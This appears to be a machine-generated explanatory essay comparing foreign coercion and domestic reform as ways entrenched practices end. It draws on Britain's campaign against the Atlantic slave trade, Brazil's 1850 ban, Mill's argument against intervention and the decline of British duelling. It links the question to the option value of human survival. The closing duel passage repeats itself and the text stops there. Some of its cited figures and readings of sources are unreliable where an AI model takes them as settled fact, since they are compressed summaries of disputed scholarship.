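# External coercion versus internal reform in ending entrenched practices

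## What is compared and why

An entrenched practice is a harmful practice that survives criticism because law, custom or powerful interests uphold it. Slavery is the best-known example. Others include duelling, the binding of girls' feet in China, and apartheid, South Africa's system of racial separation and white rule. Each had critics long before it ended, and scholars still disagree about what ended it. Some give most of the credit to foreign navies, sanctions and armies, while others give it to people within those societies who turned against the practices.

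External coercion is the use of force, imposed law, sanctions or threats by an outside power to end a practice within a society. In internal reform, members of the society end the practice themselves through persuasion, law, protest or revolt. The distinction depends on who acts, however violent the means, so a slave uprising counts as internal reform. A colonial government counts as an outside power even after a century in the country, because it answers to a government elsewhere.

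### Coercion, competition and example

Countries also influence each other without coercion. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), the opening article of a symposium on how free markets and democracy spread in the late twentieth century, sorts the ways countries influence each other into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. The article is about privatisation and elections rather than cruel customs, but its categories apply here well enough.

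Simmons and colleagues describe coercion as a powerful country deliberately changing the costs and opportunities that a weaker one faces, in order to get a policy it wants. Most theorists of coercion add that the weaker country would have resisted if left alone, but this is hard to check. Simmons and colleagues cite Vreeland's argument that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) because they want somebody else to impose the conditions. Such a government is carrying out its own reform and letting the IMF take the blame.

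Competition leads a country to drop a policy because rivals that have already dropped it are winning its investors or its export markets, even if nobody intends to put pressure on it. For example, foreign buyers may stop buying a country's forced-labour sugar because free-labour sugar is cheaper. A foreign government that bans the sugar in order to end the forced labour is imposing a sanction instead.

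Example covers learning and emulation. A government learns when it watches a policy succeed abroad and revises its beliefs about what works. It emulates when it copies a policy that respectable countries now have, with little evidence either way about the results. No one punishes the government for refusing in either case.

Simmons and colleagues say that to show coercion caused a change, a researcher has to identify the coercing power, show that it favoured the policy, and trace its channel of influence. If the IMF is the suspected source, for instance, the countries most dependent on IMF money should be the ones that changed. The findings in their symposium differ by policy. Competition looks like the strongest driver of investment treaties, and there is no sign of coercion behind cuts in public employment in rich countries. Gleditsch and Ward do name coercion as the main driver of democracy,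 but they use the term in an unusual sense. They mean that strong pro-democracy groups in neighbouring countries were a source of power for would-be democratisers at home, not that a great power gave orders.

The categories are hard to separate in other cases too. A borrower may follow the IMF's advice because the loan depends on it, because its own economists have come to believe the advice, or both. Simmons and colleagues also describe "soft" coercion, in which a powerful country merely sets a standard that others find awkward to ignore. This falls outside the definition above, which requires a power that acts in order to end the practice.

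### The forms of coercion

The mildest form of external coercion is diplomatic pressure, such as protests, demands for a treaty, or a threat to break off relations. Sanctions come next and cut trade, finance or travel. Naval action stops ships or closes ports. Under colonial law, an outside power that already governs the territory bans the practice by decree and punishes offenders in its own courts. Under military occupation, a foreign army has removed or subdued the government and can rewrite the law entirely.

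Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter sets out a version of the lower part of this ladder. Article 41 lets the Security Council call on states to cut economic relations and communications, partially or completely, and to sever diplomatic relations. If the Council considers that these measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, Article 42 allows "demonstrations, blockade, and other operations by air, sea, or land forces". The Charter is concerned with threats to peace, not with reforming customs, and it mentions neither colonial law nor occupation.

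Who decides whether to end the practice matters more than the exact ranking of the forms of external coercion. Diplomatic pressure and sanctions leave the target's rulers in place, and those rulers decide whether to give in. Naval action mostly does the same, although a navy that seizes ships can stop a trade at sea even if the government on land objects. Under colonial law and occupation, the outsider decides. Local people may then obey a law that none of their own leaders chose, which is one reason to ask what they will do once the outsider leaves.

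More force does not automatically mean more effect, either. A quiet threat that works on the first day never reaches the later rungs.

### Four things that "ending" can mean

When a historian writes that a practice ended in a certain year, the sentence can refer to any of four outcomes:

1. A government passes a law against the practice.
2. The practice declines.
3. The decline outlasts the enforcer, meaning the power whose troops, officials or sanctions keep an imposed reform in force.
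4. People come to think the practice wrong.

Textbooks usually date the end of a practice to the law against it, because laws have definite dates. But a legal promise can be a long way from a change in behaviour. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Chang of International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but this led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Poorer governments signed without the money to keep the promise. Simmons and colleagues see this more as a sign of how strong the international norm had become than as bad faith.

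Practices can also decline without any law, if they become expensive or unfashionable. Behaviour does not always match belief. People may give up a custom they still admire because the fines are heavy, or keep one they privately dislike because their neighbours would shun them for dropping it.

The four outcomes need different evidence. The first can be checked in the statute book. The second requires counts of how many people still follow the practice, and a ban makes those counts less reliable because it gives offenders a reason to hide. The third can only be measured by waiting, since a low figure during an occupation is very weak evidence of what the figure will be ten years after the troops leave. The fourth requires a way to find out what people think when no official is listening.

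### Why credit is hard to assign

Foreign pressure and domestic reform usually occur together. Foreign pressure tends to fall on societies already debating the practice, and local campaigners tend to look abroad for support. Sometimes a third cause, such as a fall in transport costs or a change in world prices, can push many countries the same way in the same decade without any country coercing or copying another.

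Outsiders also choose where to intervene, which distorts any count of successes and failures. Game Theory 101's *Selection Problems*, a teaching page, explains the problem for sanctions. Where sanctions would hurt most, the target gives in to the threat and nobody imposes them. The sanctions researchers can observe are therefore weaker than average. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, tried to correct for this by jointly estimating whether a government imposes sanctions and whether they succeed. He found that the two processes are linked, so a study of imposed sanctions alone starts from a skewed sample.

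Selection can bias the comparison in either direction. *Endogenous Sample Selection*, part of an online statistics textbook, describes people who take up a treatment because they already have a problem. They look worse than people who never took it, even if the treatment helps. Outside powers that intervene only against the most stubborn practices will look ineffective for the same reason, while powers that target weak states, where the practice was dying anyway, will look more effective than they are. A raw success rate is therefore of little use without knowing how the powers chose where to intervene.

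Pride also affects how much credit people give their own country. In *Competing national memories of World War II*, Roediger, Abel and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,338 people from 11 countries. They asked respondents from eight former Allied countries what percentage of the victory their own country had contributed. The average answers added up to 309%. Russians claimed 75% for the Soviet Union, Americans 54% and Britons 51%. Respondents were then asked to divide 100% among all eight Allies and "other countries". The British figure fell to 29% and the American to 37%, but the Russian figure fell only to 64%. Respondents from the other ten countries gave the Soviet Union 20% on average.

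Roediger and colleagues attribute much of the result to the ease with which people recall their own side's efforts. Ignorance of basic facts does not explain it, since respondents in most of the countries scored around 90% on a quiz about the war. Patriotism cannot be the only cause, because research reported in The Psychologist found the same inflation even for fictitious territories.

This evidence concerns ordinary people's memories of a war, so it is weak grounds for accusing professional historians of reform of bias. A large claim can also be fair. Roediger and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union did carry much of the burden if deaths measure contribution. Still, a former imperial power has naval records and statues of its own abolitionists, while a former colony has its own martyrs, and it would be surprising if their schoolbooks agreed.

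### What a counterfactual claim is

A claim that one thing caused another is usually a counterfactual claim, which means it is about what would have happened without the first thing. An invented example shows how much can depend on it.

Suppose a kingdom lets creditors take a debtor's children as servants. Forty thousand children are in service when preachers begin to campaign against the custom. Twenty years later the number is 30,000. A foreign navy then blockades the ports and demands that the custom end. The king bans it within months, and 5,000 children remain in service five years after the blockade began.

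Whether the blockade caused the decline depends on how many children would have been in service at that date without it. If the old trend of 500 fewer children a year had continued, the figure would have been 27,500, and the kingdom would have needed 50 years to get down to 5,000 instead of five. In that case, the navy saved 45 years. But suppose that the king's heir was a devoted follower of the preachers, and that the old king died three years after the blockade began. A ban was then coming anyway, and the navy saved about three years. The navy deserves much less credit in the second case because the imagined alternative is different, even though the record of what happened is the same.

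The ban might not have happened without the preachers either. Perhaps the king gave in only because half his ministers already agreed with them, and he would otherwise have waited out the blockade. In that case the ban needed both the navy and the preachers, and there is no sensible way to assign each a share of the credit.

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, observed that political scientists routinely test causal claims by referring to cases in which the supposed cause is absent, and that the status of this method was unclear. Runhardt, in *Counterfactual Evidence for Causal Claims in Case Studies*, argues that observations from the case itself are never enough, and that the researcher must also use other cases, social theory or statistical generalisations. For the invented kingdom, a suitable comparison would be a similar kingdom with similar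 preachers that no navy ever visited. Real history seldom provides such a close match, and much of the disagreement about particular practices is about which comparison comes closest.

### Three views

On the **outside-force view**, many entrenched practices would have lasted much longer without coercion from outside. The people who profit from a practice often also control the law, so critics at home can win the argument and still fail to end the practice for generations.

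On the **reform-from-within view**, change lasts only when members of the society bring it about themselves. A foreign ban lasts only as long as foreigners enforce it, and it may even rally people in defense of the practice.

On the **alliance view**, outside pressure works mainly by strengthening reformers already active in the country, so it has little effect where there are none.

Some of the disagreement between these views arises because they concern different outcomes. The outside-force view is most persuasive about laws and the first steep decline in a practice, while the reform-from-within view is mostly about whether the change lasts and what people believe. Both could be right about the same country. But they conflict over how long the practice would have lasted if outsiders had stayed away, and whether an imposed reform survives after they leave.

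### Why it matters: the option value argument

An option is worth keeping when people might need it later and could not get it back once lost. According to the option value argument, preventing human extinction is good for this reason, because survivors can later correct their mistakes, whereas extinction is permanent. Later generations may know more, reason better and hold better values. They could abandon a practice that their ancestors defended, or decide against a vast project, such as settling other planets, if they saw that it would do more harm than good. So even someone who is unsure whether humanity's future will be good on balance has a reason to keep humanity in existence and leave the decision to people better placed to make it. The strength of this argument is disputed, and one critical essay is titled *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*.

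The argument works only to the extent that survivors correct their mistakes, and the ending of entrenched practices is some of the best evidence on whether they do. That evidence comes from a world of many states, where a neighbour might force a society to reform if it refused to do so itself. A future civilisation could instead have a single authority, with no rival or outside power able to constrain it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, lists a permanent world government among the possible causes of lock-in, a point after which some feature of civilisation, such as its ruling values, is very unlikely to change.

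If past corrections needed outsiders, a world without outsiders may correct itself less than we would expect from history, and the option value of survival would be smaller. If insiders brought about nearly all of those corrections, a single global order loses little by having no neighbours. On the alliance view, the loss is somewhere in between, because reformers would still exist but would have no allies abroad.

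## The case for outside force: Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

The best general argument for outside force is that a foreign power does not need the votes of the people who profit from a practice, so it can act where local critics cannot. Those who profit can usually defend the practice well. They or their friends sit in the legislature, and they can pay for lawyers and newspapers. Their victims normally have no vote. Other critics may have one, but the authorities can break up their meetings or force them out of the country.

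Slave societies in the Americas strongly resisted reform from within. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) describes how colonial governments in the British West Indies persecuted Protestant missionaries, whose teaching made slaves less willing to tolerate slavery. After a slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planter-led militias killed hundreds of black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches and tried to court-martial two missionaries. In the United States, abolishing slavery by law would have required a constitutional amendment, and the slave states had more than enough votes to block one. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that only war could defeat the slaveholders there.

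Waiting for slavery to become unprofitable would not have helped much either. British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. In the 35 years after Britain left the trade, sugar production in competing slave economies grew by more than 210%. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline when Britain turned against it, but Kaufmann and Pape regard this thesis as discredited.

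Slaves did free themselves in Haiti, through a revolt that began in 1791, but other colonies then bought more people. History Reclaimed, a website that defends Britain's historical record, points out that the number of Africans transported kept rising after the revolt, and so did their price.

### The campaign at sea

Parliament banned British participation in the slave trade in 1807. For the next few years the Royal Navy could stop foreign slave ships with little legal difficulty, because Britain was at war with nearly every other slave-trading country. Once the wars ended, a warship had no right to stop a merchant ship flying another country's flag, so the Royal Navy, though the strongest in the world, could not act against a French or Spanish slaver unless France or Spain agreed.

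Between 1808 and 1826, the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil all agreed in principle to end the trade, but they were much less willing to let Britain enforce the promise. British diplomats most wanted a mutual right of search, which would let each country's warships stop and search the other's merchant ships. A captured ship would then go before a Court of Mixed Commission, with officials from both countries, so that no government had to hand its citizens over to a purely British court. Britain also wanted these courts to condemn ships that were obviously fitted out for slaving but had no slaves on board. Otherwise a captain could wait off the African coast with an empty hold, in full view of a patrol, and load his captives once the patrol had moved on.

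Each treaty covered only one flag, so when Britain closed a flag to slavers, they sailed under another, often that of the United States. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing to stop slavers from using its flag until 1862. From 1811 to 1850, ships still carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic every decade.

Britain became more aggressive from about 1835. Spain accepted a model treaty that year. Portugal held out, and in 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent. In 1842 Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain, and more mixed commissions followed at Luanda, Boa Vista and Cape Town, according to the chronology in Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*. The West African patrol grew from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about fifteen, and then to about thirty from 1844.

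These methods worked badly against strong countries. In 1841 Britain claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but backed down after fierce opposition. France had agreed to mutual search in 1831, but British seizures of French ships caused so much anger that Britain had to accept the agreement's suspension in 1845. France left the trade for good only after its 1848 revolution, when it freed the slaves in its colonies. Kaufmann and Pape accept that British pressure had little to do with this.

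Brazil was weaker. In 1845 its government declared that its anti-slave-trade treaty of 1826 had lapsed, and closed the mixed commission in Rio de Janeiro. Britain's Parliament responded with the Aberdeen Act, which authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships anyway. In June 1850 British warships went further and entered Brazilian waters and harbours. Their crews burned slave ships and slave depots on shore, and chased slavers inland. Brazil passed a new law against slave imports that September.

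That left Cuba, a Spanish colony where an earlier British effort had gone badly wrong. In 1840 Britain made David Turnbull, a committed abolitionist, its consul-general in Havana. He was to press for a register of existing slaves and for the mixed court to have the power to free illegally imported people even after they had landed. A slave revolt in 1844 led to the harsh suppression of free black people, and an 1845 law forbade searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves.

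British ships tried seizing ships in Cuban waters in 1858, but withdrew because London feared that the United States might take the island in response. The United States agreed to mutual search in 1862, and Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape count Cuba as a success for British coercion, but the ban came only after the United States, in the middle of a civil war over slavery, had stopped objecting to British searches.

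### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease, and that it cost a little under 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid, which the recipient may spend anywhere, averaged 0.23% of national product between 1975 and 1996.

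Besides sailors, the death toll includes soldiers garrisoned in West Africa, members of inland expeditions and officials of the mixed court in Sierra Leone.

The money needs more explanation. Kaufmann and Pape break it down as follows:

| Source of loss | % of national income, yearly average 1808–67 |
|---|---|
| Suppression itself (naval, diplomatic and legal costs) | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
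| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total as printed | 1.78 |

The eight items add up to 1.95. The difference between this sum and the published total equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left that row out to avoid counting the same goods twice, or they may have made a mistake.

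The ships, diplomats and courts account for only 0.05 points, less than 3% of the printed total. About three-quarters of the total is business that Britain lost, mostly because it decided to stop its own slave trading in 1807 and free its own slaves in 1833. It would have lost much of this business even if it had never stopped a foreign ship. The compensation also belongs on the domestic side, since Parliament paid £20 million, about 5% of a year's national income, to get slave owners in British colonies to accept emancipation.

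The headline figure therefore mostly measures how much Britain gave up to reform itself, and it is a counterfactual estimate, since nobody can observe the profits of slave voyages that never sailed. Coercing other countries was cheap by comparison, at least in money. This helps the outside-force view in one respect, because other countries could afford a policy that costs a twentieth of one per cent of national income. But it makes the campaign weaker evidence that a great power will pay an enormous price to reform foreigners.

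Coercion also carried risks that the table does not show. The patrols contributed to war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853. The dispute over searches also damaged relations with France in the 1840s, which pushed Britain towards an alliance with Russia that it would have preferred to avoid.

### How much the patrols achieved

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80% of the slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. They do not show how they calculated this. Since they describe both Brazil and Cuba as acting under British coercion, the figure depends heavily on whether Brazil would have stopped anyway.

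The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, in *The Long Campaign* (2025), give less credit to the patrols themselves. Using new archival data on the growth of the patrols, they compared two explanations for the end of the trade, enforcement against slave ships and changes in the countries that bought slaves. A Marginal Revolution blog post on their research, *The British War on Slavery* (2025), gives the main results. At the peak, around 1850, more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery duty. Over the campaign, the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but were "at best only modestly successful" at reducing the trade. The big fall came when Brazil passed its law of 1850.

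A rough comparison makes the modest effect plausible. Slavers carried about 525,000 people a decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, or about 2.1 million in total. The navy freed 150,000 people, some of them after 1850, equal to about 7% of that total. A slaver who expects to lose one cargo in fourteen can raise his prices and keep sailing. Patrols also deter some voyages, which capture counts miss, so the true effect was probably larger than 7%. But deterrence cannot have been very strong, because by the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, close to the record of the 1780s, even though the patrol had doubled in size.

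British trade policy was partly to blame for this. Until 1846 Britain charged higher duties on foreign sugar than on sugar from its own colonies, where slavery had ended. It then removed the difference because consumers wanted cheaper sugar. Planters in Brazil and Cuba bought more slaves to expand production, so British consumers helped pay for the slave trade while the British navy was trying to stop it.

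Being taken off a slave ship did not guarantee a decent life. The historian Jake Subryan Richards, who has traced these people through archives on four continents, says in LSE's *Liberated Africans after the slave trade* that the process of leaving slavery did not necessarily bring them justice.

Gwee and Tan's result does not refute Kaufmann and Pape, because the two pairs define British influence differently. Kaufmann and Pape include everything Britain did to coerce Brazil. Gwee and Tan treat the Brazilian law as a change on the buyers' side, although they accept that the Aberdeen Act helped bring it about. If British pressure produced the law, Britain can deserve most of the credit even though its patrols caught few ships.

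### Why Brazil acted in 1850

Brazil's parliament had already banned slave imports in 1831 and declared that Africans landed from then on were free. The law was partly a result of British pressure, because Brazil had promised in the treaty of 1826 to end the trade. But that pressure was still only diplomatic, and planters wanted labour for their coffee estates. Local officials ignored the landings and juries acquitted importers. Over the next two decades, slavers landed several hundred thousand Africans, all legally free and nearly all held as slaves. Brazilians still describe a measure taken for show as *para inglês ver*, "for the English to see", a phrase often traced to this law.

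Brazil's 1850 law against the slave trade worked. British officials estimated that about 54,000 slaves reached Brazil in 1849 and only about 3,000 in 1851. Imports never recovered, even after Britain disbanded its West African squadron at the end of the 1860s.

*The Royal Navy in the front line against slavery*, an essay in The Critic, gives the simplest explanation, crediting the navy with ending the slave trade to Brazil. In 1970, the historian Leslie Bethell made the scholarly case that British pressure was the cause. Later historians looked for causes inside Brazil. Dale Graden emphasised slaveholders' fear of revolt, which grew as more newly captured Africans arrived. Others pointed to the yellow fever that reached Brazil in 1849, which many Brazilians blamed on slave ships.

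The fear of revolt was real, but it does not explain very well why the trade ended in 1850. African-born slaves and freedmen staged a frightening uprising in the city of Salvador in 1835, yet Brazilians kept buying slaves in huge numbers for another 15 years. Yellow fever fits the date much better, but a government worried mainly about disease could have quarantined the ships and let the trade continue.

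Needell (2001), in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, re-examines the evidence on slavery, the African trade and the epidemic. He questions both of these newer explanations and agrees with Bethell that British pressure was central. But he gives more weight than Bethell did to Brazilian politics, particularly the leaders in office at the time and how the state dealt with society.

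The laws of 1831 and 1850 had such different results partly because the ministers of 1850 had a stronger central government behind them. The new law, named after the justice minister, Eusébio de Queirós, sent importers to naval courts instead of friendly local juries. The Royal Navy could burn ships in a harbour, but it could not police thousands of miles of Brazilian coast or control what Brazilian magistrates did. British force best explains why the government acted in 1850 and not years later, but the steep fall in imports also required Brazilians willing to enforce the law.

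It is hard to say how much sooner Brazil's slave trade ended because of British pressure. If the trade would otherwise have continued for just five more years, with imports at the level of 1849, the pressure spared about 270,000 people from being shipped there. At that scale, even a small acceleration mattered a great deal. This supports the outside-force view, and arguments about ultimate causes tend to miss it.

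### The end of slavery in Brazil

The British campaign targeted the slave trade at sea, not slavery on land in Africa, India, the Gulf or Brazil. In Brazil, slavery lasted 38 years after the law of 1850, and no foreign navy compelled the country to end it.

In 1871 the Brazilian parliament passed a law freeing children born to slave mothers from then on, although their mothers' owners could keep them working until they were 21. A mass abolitionist movement grew in the 1880s. Slaves began to leave the plantations in large numbers, and army officers objected to hunting them down. Parliament abolished slavery in May 1888, without compensation to the owners, and Princess Isabel signed the law while her father, the emperor, was abroad. This is internal reform under the definitions used here, and the slaves who left the plantations were some of the most important reformers.

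Defenders of the outside-force view can still argue that the end of the slave trade to Brazil in 1850 contributed to abolition in 1888. Deaths among Brazil's slaves outnumbered births, so their number was bound to shrink without new captives from Africa. As slaves became scarcer and more expensive, many owners in the poorer north sold theirs to coffee planters in the south, and whole provinces lost their stake in slavery. If the trade had continued, slavery might well have lasted past 1888.

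But cutting off imports was not enough to end slavery in the American South. Slavery was still growing there in 1860, half a century after the United States banned slave imports, because the slave population increased through births. Other countries' example also influenced Brazil. By 1886 every other country in the Americas had abolished slavery, and Brazilian politicians knew this reflected badly on them. This is the kind of influence without threats that Simmons and colleagues call emulation.

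### The reform of Britain

Britain could coerce other countries only because it had changed its own policy. It had previously been the largest slave trader. In the late eighteenth century, British ships took around 50,000 Africans a year to the Caribbean, according to History Today's *Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries*.

Kaufmann and Pape find that most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, yet hardly anyone was prepared to act before the 1780s. The push for abolition came from the Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists who stood outside the Church of England or were drifting away from it. The law barred Dissenters from the universities and various public offices. Many of them saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church hierarchy as parts of one corrupt system, and the Church itself owned two slave plantations on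 Barbados. They also believed that God punished nations for their sins, and many people took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a warning.

These campaigners saw attacking slavery as a way of saving England. Kaufmann and Pape think this explains why the campaigners accepted such heavy losses. Someone who believes he lives in a basically just country has a reason to protect its wealth and strength, and some conservatives who disliked slavery opposed abolition for that reason. The Dissenters thought a corrupt country had little worth protecting until it reformed.

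Abolitionists were also very good at organising. In 1791–92 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the adult male population. Parliament still did not pass an abolition bill until 1807, partly because the French Revolution had made reform look dangerous. Many conservatives then accepted the bill as a way to look responsive to public opinion without changing the political order at home, since the harm would fall on planters overseas. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain a "saintly logroll", in which politicians adopt a committed moral minority's cause for their own reasons and get little in return except some of the minority's respectability.

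The same domestic politics kept the navy working against the slave trade after 1832, when electoral reform gave the vote to many middle-class men. Dissenters then made up about 21% of the electorate. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart, so either party risked losing an election if it offended Dissenters. Lord Melbourne's government fell in 1841 after it proposed to let in more slave-grown sugar.

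Ideology and national prestige, as well as electoral calculation, drove support for the patrols. Gwee and Tan examined the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main factor behind support for them. Wills (2012), a history of the West Africa squadron, describes the squadron as instrumental in changing Britain's image from slave trader to emancipator. Kaufmann and Pape report that in 1850, the year of the raids on Brazil, arguments about prestige helped defeat a motion to bring the squadron home.

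Not everyone accepts such a religious account. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, describes a reforming wing of the British ruling class that came to see abolition as a fitting aim for the empire after its defeat in America. He adds that Haiti's former slaves, who had beaten Napoleon's army, were useful allies in Britain's war with France. He also notes that Parliament knew the United States was about to end its own slave imports and did not want the Americans to take the moral credit. These considerations may well have affected the timing of abolition in 1807, but they do less to explain why Britain kept up its campaign against the trade for sixty years, through wars and changes of government.

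Kaufmann and Pape think foreign campaigners contributed very little. American Quakers supplied some early pamphlets, but the link with French abolitionists harmed the British movement by letting opponents portray it as revolutionary. No outside power forced Britain to give up the trade, and none could have after its victory at Trafalgar in 1805.

The outside-force view therefore needs an explanation of where well-intentioned enforcers come from. In Britain they came from internal reform, which nearly failed. The abolitionists never had their own majority in Parliament, and Kaufmann and Pape attribute the movement's success partly to luck in finding allies. Without that luck, the world's strongest navy would have continued to protect British slave ships.

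## The case for reform from within: the end of duelling

Britain's decision to give up its own slave trade is one example of reform from within, but the classic argument for such reform is about political freedom. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked whether a free country may send troops to help another people overthrow their own rulers. He answered "as a general rule, No", mainly because of what he predicted would happen afterwards.

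### Mill's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Free institutions always have enemies at home. Whoever controls the army and the treasury can abolish them, or keep them as empty forms.
2. They survive only if the people are determined to defend them.
3. People develop this determination mainly by struggling for freedom, because they grow attached to what they have fought and made sacrifices for.
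4. The only good evidence that a people has it is that enough of them to win will "brave labour and danger" for their liberation.
5. If foreigners do the fighting, the people get the institutions without the determination, and soon lose them.

Mill knew the objection that people who have always lived under a tyrant cannot learn to be free until somebody frees them. He accepted that this would settle the matter if an invasion could make them free, but he thought it could not. He said outside help could "seldom" be right, which stops short of ruling it out. He also admitted that countries that free themselves often slide back into despotism too.

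Mill made an exception for rulers who depend on foreign troops, since a people determined enough to beat its own government may still lose to a foreign army. His example was Hungary, where Russia helped Austria crush a revolution in 1849. He thought Britain would have been right to threaten to fight for the Hungarians if Russia joined in.

The reasoning also applies fairly easily to entrenched practices. A ban on slavery has domestic opponents too, and someone has to defend it against the former slave owners after the foreign troops leave.

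The American political theorist Michael Walzer restates the argument in a commentary in Urbinati and Zakaras's *J. S. Mill's Political Thought* (2007). Mill sometimes writes as if a people must earn its freedom by being brave, but Walzer gives more weight to the practical point that a revolution has to change a political culture, which only the people who live in it can do. In creating a free state, they become the kind of citizens it needs. *The politics of rescue*, an essay on humanitarian intervention, applies the same thought to groups that have to go on living together after a conflict. Their settlement will not be stable unless it is "locally grounded".

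Walzer also points out a gap in the argument. It explains why the generation that fought for freedom will defend it, but not why their children, who inherit it without fighting, will do the same. He thinks Mill would answer that citizens keep freedom alive by taking an active part in politics. But this answer weakens the case against outsiders, because if those children can learn to value freedom through politics, people freed by a foreign army might too. Step 3 therefore describes only one good route to the necessary determination, and we can't work out from first principles whether imposed reforms will last.

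### Victims who cannot struggle

Mill's test requires enough people "to prevail in the contest", so a small or disarmed group can fail it even if its members are united, brave and entirely committed to ending a practice.

Jeff McMahan develops this objection in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination* (1996) against Walzer, who wants the local balance of forces to decide a civil war. He argues that this balance often has little to do with how many people support each side. Governments can collect taxes, control information and receive aid from abroad. In Bosnia in the 1990s, the Serb minority had access to weapons that the old Yugoslav army had left behind. Walzer lets outsiders step in to cancel the effects of an earlier foreign intervention, and McMahan sees no reason to treat other arbitrary advantages differently.

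McMahan also asks whose freedom a rule of non-intervention protects. If one group runs the state and subordinates another, the state gives self-determination only to the group in charge.

*Communal self-definition* (2011) quotes Walzer's remark that citizens under an undemocratic government "are always free to rebel". The remark would make little sense to the slaves who survived the Jamaican revolt of 1831, but Walzer does not apply his rule against intervention to slavery. As McMahan explains, he allows intervention in cases of enslavement or massacre, and later added mass expulsion. An article for the Carnegie Council quotes him as saying that when a government turns "savagely" on its own people, we must doubt whether any self-governing community exists there at all. The best-known modern defender of Mill's rule therefore makes an exception for slavery, the practice on which the outside-force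 view relies most. However, this exception concerns when intervention is right, and Walzer could still be pessimistic about how long its results will last.

The other objection is that Mill applied his rule only to "civilized" nations, such as those of Christian Europe. He thought "barbarians" could not be relied on to keep any rules and were likely to benefit from foreign conquest. He was not a neutral judge, because he had spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which governed much of India.

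Walzer finds it astonishing that Mill could think Indians incapable of understanding reciprocity. He also doubts that British rule was good for them on balance, because it destroyed the Indian cloth industry and reinforced the caste system. The exemption also creates a problem within Mill's own argument. If foreign rulers can train a people for freedom, then people can acquire the determination they need without a struggle, and step 3 is too strong. If they can't, there is no reason to exempt India. Mill would presumably have said that societies at different stages need different training, but Walzer notes that few people still believe in such a ladder of historical development.

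The end of duelling in Britain is about the cleanest available test of Mill's prediction, because no foreign government ever tried to stop the practice.

### The code of honour

A duel of honour was a prearranged fight between two gentlemen over an insult. In *The Duel of Honor*, the economists Allen and Reed (2006) date the practice from about 1500 to 1900 and describe it as illegal, highly ritualised and often provoked by something trivial. Each man had a second, a friend who carried his messages, tried to negotiate an apology and, if that failed, helped to arrange the fight.

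Only gentlemen could duel. A gentleman could ignore a challenge from a shopkeeper, but not one from an equal. If he refused an equal, his opponent might publicly call him a coward, his friends would avoid him, and his fellow officers could make him leave the regiment. The Independent's *The Honour Code*, a review of a book by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, describes allegiance to this code of honour as the basis of membership in the ruling elite.

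A man who privately thought duelling stupid or sinful therefore still had a strong reason to fight. The American statesman Alexander Hamilton wrote down his moral and religious objections to duelling shortly before Aaron Burr killed him in a duel in 1804. A man with such objections needed everyone else to stop despising those who refused, which he could not bring about alone. Much later, campaigners against female genital cutting faced a similar problem and asked whole communities to give up the custom together.

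Kings and churches tried for centuries to ban duelling. The Catholic Church's Council of Trent threatened duellists with excommunication in 1563. James I of England issued proclamations against them, and in 1627 France beheaded a count who had fought in the middle of Paris. The bans had little lasting effect. In English law, killing a man in a duel was murder, but juries seldom convicted a gentleman who had fought fairly. Many of the people in charge of the law also lived by the duelling code, including William Pitt, who fought a duel in 1798 while he was prime minister.

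The threat of punishment under bans on duelling was a weak deterrent for men who were already risking death to avoid disgrace, and it may even have made them look braver. The duellists' own rulers imposed these bans, so a decree can fail for lack of local support whether it comes from domestic or foreign rulers.

### How duelling ended in Britain

Appiah begins *The Honor Code* (2010) with a duel that the Duke of Wellington fought on 21 March 1829, while he was prime minister. VPM's *An Awkward Encounter* (2010) reprints Appiah's account. Wellington's government was removing legal restrictions on Catholics, and the Earl of Winchilsea, a leading opponent, had published an accusation against the duke. Wellington challenged him to a duel.

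Wellington and Winchilsea met at Battersea Fields, south of the Thames. Wellington's second, who was also his secretary of war, measured out twelve paces. Wellington fired first and did not hit Winchilsea, who then fired into the air. Winchilsea's second announced that the earl now felt free to make amends, and took a written apology out of his pocket. After some argument, and an amendment from the doctor, everyone agreed on the wording, and the duke rode away.

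Lord Winchilsea brought a written apology to his duel with the Duke of Wellington, who was then prime minister. Under the code, he would have looked like a coward if he had offered it before facing the duke's pistol, so both men risked their lives before he handed it over.

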